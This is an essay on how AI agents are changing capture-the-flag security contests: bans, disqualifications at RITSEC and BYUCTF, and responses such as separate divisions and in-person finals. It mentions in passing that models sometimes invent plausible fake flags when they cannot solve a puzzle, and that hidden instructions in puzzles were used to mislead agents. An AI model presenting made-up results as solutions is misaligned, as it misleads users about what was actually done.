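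The author concludes that open online contests have become "pay-to-win", because a team that can afford more computing solves all the challenges faster. The author also doubts that the rankings measure skill with AI, since most of the necessary software is free or a model can write it on request. That doubt counts against Merket's explanation, which credits his own workflow. The point about spending applies less to FLARE-On because it opens only one puzzle at a time.

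The essay contains hardly any data, but a student contest held a month earlier provides some. RITSEC, a club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, banned players from using language models to solve its puzzles. Of the 50 highest-ranked teams on CTFtime, which ranks teams across contests, 36 entered and the organisers disqualified 28, according to sylvie.fyi (2026), a retrospective by the person in charge of the puzzles. The organisers checked the top of the scoreboard most closely and relied largely on circumstantial evidence, so the true number may be a little different. But if most leading teams used agents despite a ban, they presumably also use them in contests that allow them.

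Some players compare language models to chess engines, which have been stronger than any human for years, yet chess has survived. The author replies that chess players train with engines but are not allowed to consult them during a game. Chess organisers can also watch the players at the board, while a contest with thousands of entrants at home has no comparable supervision.

### The reply from the hardest contests

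Others in the field say that AI has only made strong players stronger. Many contests use dynamic scoring, in which a puzzle is worth fewer points the more teams solve it. If agents can solve thirty puzzles worth 50 points each but not five others worth 500 each, every team with an agent gets the same 1,500 points, and the remaining 2,500 go to teams whose human players can solve the harder puzzles. Include Security reported in April 2026 that human solvers still decided the winners of the hardest contests in this way. At the DEF CON contest in August 2025, players had solved two puzzles with major help from language models, which were not much use on the rest. Members of Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told the firm that the best contests still had enjoyable puzzles that resisted AI.

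But the margin was already shrinking. By December 2025, agents could apparently solve the cryptography puzzles at hxp, another very hard contest. The Hack The Box figures that Pogorelec reports date from November 2025, and in them the AI teams' advantage was much smaller among elite teams.

*The CTF scene is dead* concedes that some puzzles still defeat AI but says this doesn't save the rankings. Very few people play in the hardest finals, and they usually have to get through an easier qualifying round first. If agents can solve the qualifying round, some of the people best able to handle the final will never reach it. The RITSEC retrospective supports this, reporting that after the 2026 qualifier run by the team DiceGang, most of the community thought nobody could place well there without handing at least some of the solving to AI.

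FLARE-On has no qualifying round, and until recently its last puzzles were hard enough to separate the best players. In February 2026, the reverse-engineering site crackmes.one ran a similar contest that was still very hard. It was modelled on FLARE-On, with twelve puzzles to solve in one week, and Moritz from the FLARE team was one of the puzzle authors. Of 2,331 registered players, 710 solved at least one puzzle and only 20 solved them all (crackmes.one, 2026). That is 0.9 percent, compared with 6.6 percent at FLARE-On in 2025, although FLARE-On players had four weeks. The site's recap doesn't mention AI, so some of the 20 may have used agents. But if an ordinary AI subscription and a one-line prompt had been enough to solve every puzzle, many more people would have finished.

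By September that protection was gone, at least among the top players. Nine players had full scores on the first night, so only speed separated the leaders, and agents have their greatest advantage in speed.

### What RITSEC's organisers found

RITSEC's contest, held over a weekend in early April, had 36 puzzles and a rule against using AI "to autonomously solve challenges". The organisers meant the rule to be stricter than its wording suggests. A player could ask Claude to explain a common type of attack, but could not show a model the puzzle files or anything derived from them. SuperFashi's single question about Project Chimera would have broken this rule.

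The challenge lead wrote several puzzles that a competent person would need 20 to 30 minutes to solve but an agent could solve almost at once. One calculates each character of the flag by tetration, which means stacking powers into a tower, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256. The numbers soon become far too big to calculate in full. For example, 3 raised to the power 3<sup>27</sup> has about 3.6 trillion digits. But the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat every 64 steps, so only the exponent's own remainder after division by 64 matters. Since 3<sup>27</sup> is 7,625,597,484,987, that remainder is 59, and the calculation reduces to

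3<sup>59</sup> mod 256 = 59

A language model immediately identifies both the calculation and the shortcut, which a person has to work out one after the other. Another puzzle hid a simulated processor inside a web page's styling code. Players had to find it, extract the machine code it was running and reverse-engineer that code. Many teams seemed to have done all this within ten minutes.

The organisers timed each team from its first flag, an easy one that everybody gets at the start. Players also had to submit flags as soon as they found them, so nobody could explain a burst of quick answers by claiming to have saved them up. The organisers asked teams with suspicious times to explain how they had solved particular puzzles, and didn't disqualify anyone for speed alone.

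Players who had done the work usually enjoyed explaining it and had opinions about the puzzle. Most of the teams the organisers questioned instead sent perfectly formatted documents with "no soul" and scripts whose progress messages were written in a style typical of language models. The most common reason for disqualification was submitting a flag that a model had made up. When a model can't solve a puzzle, it sometimes produces a fake flag that fits the puzzle's theme, and an inattentive player submits it. The organisers considered these fakes so obvious that they disqualified the team first and heard its side only if it appealed.

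In the end the organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Around 20 appealed, and only WombatWarfare succeeded. CTFtime (2026) lists that team fourth in the final table, so the mistake would have removed one of the best results in the contest. The appeals don't show how often the organisers were wrong, because they were reviewing their own decisions and most of the disqualified teams didn't appeal.

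Two of the disqualified teams seem to have been from AI companies. The challenge lead identified one as a team of Anthropic staff, and the other team said it was from the Chinese company Z.ai. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards.

The organisers only had time to check the top 50 or so teams, plus the leading academic and local teams. The final table still includes four teams with names beginning "codex", between 178th and 252nd place. Two of these names end in ten-digit numbers that, read as computer clock times, fall during the contest, so a program may well have registered those two teams. The challenge lead believes a full check would have caught many more teams.

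The bans divided the players. Voters on CTFtime, who help decide how much a contest counts in the site's ratings, mostly gave RITSEC either the maximum of 72 or the minimum of 1. Several praised the organisers for acting against AI use. Others complained of vague rules and "vibe banning", and one objected that half the scoreboard had gone. Some organisers voted for their own event, and some of the critics may have been on disqualified teams, so the votes are not a reliable measure of players' opinions. The complaint about vague rules has some merit, because a team that read "autonomously" in its ordinary sense could have asked a model about one function without realising that the organisers would object.

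An organiser of BYUCTF, another university contest, describes a similar experience in *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4.dev, 2026). The organisers disqualified the first 21 teams and kept going until they had ten that appeared clean, which delayed the results for days. Many of the 65 had opened second accounts to get around a limit on guesses, and not all had used AI, which the organisers often found hard to prove. In most cases only one member of a team had cheated, so the organisers kept the teams' names private.

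### Other responses and their costs

LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, bans generative AI entirely, including chat windows and AI autocomplete in code editors, though players may use translation software. In *The no-LLM policy*, the organisers reject a partial ban because everybody can understand a total one, and because a free chatbot may soon be able to solve a reverse-engineering puzzle from its decompiled code alone. They admit that they can't enforce the ban when players use their own computers, and say they will rely on trust, as contests already do with rules against sharing flags.

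At the 2026 LakeCTF final, held in person at EPFL, ten teams with 80 players in total spent eight hours on about 20 puzzles. They also played Mortal Kombat and fished a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with string. Scores ranged from 657 to 1,843, separating the teams much more clearly than at BSidesSF, where 16 teams had full marks. LakeCTF co-founder Luca Di Bartolomeo told EPFL (2026) that without AI the differences in skill and preparation were easy to see. The players EPFL quoted also liked the AI ban, although EPFL was writing about its own event.

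An in-person final is expensive and excludes most of the people who would like to play. Google could not host FLARE-On's thousands of players in person. It could invite the fastest finishers to a short supervised round, but the use of AI agents might already have affected who qualified.

UMassCTF let teams choose between two divisions with the same puzzles. The regular division allowed agents. The "Old Fashioned" division allowed chatbots for asking questions, writing scripts and debugging, but not agents that return a flag without meaningful human involvement. The organisers considered monitoring software too invasive and relied on players' honour (UMassCTF, 2026). They gave prizes only in the regular division, to remove any material reason to cheat in the other. The drawback is that people who solve the puzzles themselves compete only for reputation. KalmarCTF had earlier tried a less strict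 version that let teams declare that they used little AI and appear on a separate scoreboard, also without prizes. The RITSEC challenge lead says that players generally liked it.

A few academic events assume that everyone uses AI. The NDSS Symposium's *Call for Competition Challenges* describes a four-hour student contest in which every team gets a commercial model of its choice through the organisers' platform, which should reduce the advantage of richer teams. A hardware-security contest at IEEE HOST requires finalists to submit all their AI logs and a document explaining how they used the tools. Logs like these would resolve most of the open questions about Merket's run. Reading them is feasible for a small academic contest but much harder for one with hundreds of finishers.

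Organisers can also write harder puzzles. Agents struggle most with puzzles that require guessing what the author was thinking, and with obscure software whose documentation is missing or wrong. People don't much like the guessing puzzles, according to Include Security. An author also has to anticipate what the next model will be able to do, and an agent may solve a puzzle in minutes that took weeks to write. Hiding instructions in a puzzle to mislead an agent no longer works well enough to be worth the trouble, according to sylvie.fyi.

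### Learning and ranking

How much AI's effect on rankings matters depends on what a contest is for. In the 2022 announcement, Harbour invited players to test their skills and "pick up some new ones along the way", and every finisher gets the same prize. The FLARE team bases many of its puzzles on problems it has met in malware analysis, according to Google Cloud Security (2025). A player who spends three weeks on them and finishes 200th may learn more than one who finishes on the first night, and other players' use of AI agents doesn't reduce what that player learns.

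*The CTF scene is dead* argues that this underestimates how much the scoreboard matters. Beginners keep going partly because they can see themselves climb. If automated teams fill the places above them, beginners feel pressure to use agents before they understand what the agents are doing for them. The article recommends that they use training sites instead. The problem seems more serious for contests that run every weekend than for FLARE-On, where players have a month and many just want to finish.

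The ranking matters more to employers, especially since FireEye started FLARE-On partly to find recruits. A high place used to be good evidence that someone could reverse-engineer an unfamiliar program unaided. Now an employer would have to ask how the person did it. Some employers might be just as happy with a candidate who gets quick results from an agent, but contest results are limited evidence of that too because, as Include Security points out, professional testers search much larger systems for an unknown number of flaws.

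RITSEC's method suggests that asking players to explain their solutions would be a better test. crackmes.one already gives prizes for the best write-ups as well as for the highest places. Written explanations may not stay reliable for long, because models keep getting better at writing them, and the RITSEC challenge lead doubts that the current signs of AI use will still work in a year. A conversation about why the player tried one approach and abandoned another would be harder to fake.

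Merket disclosed on RuntimeWire that Codex did the technical work. That would have disqualified him at RITSEC or LakeCTF, but at UMassCTF he could have entered the regular division and competed for prizes. FLARE-On put him on the same list as everyone else, and its scoreboard does not show his disclosure.
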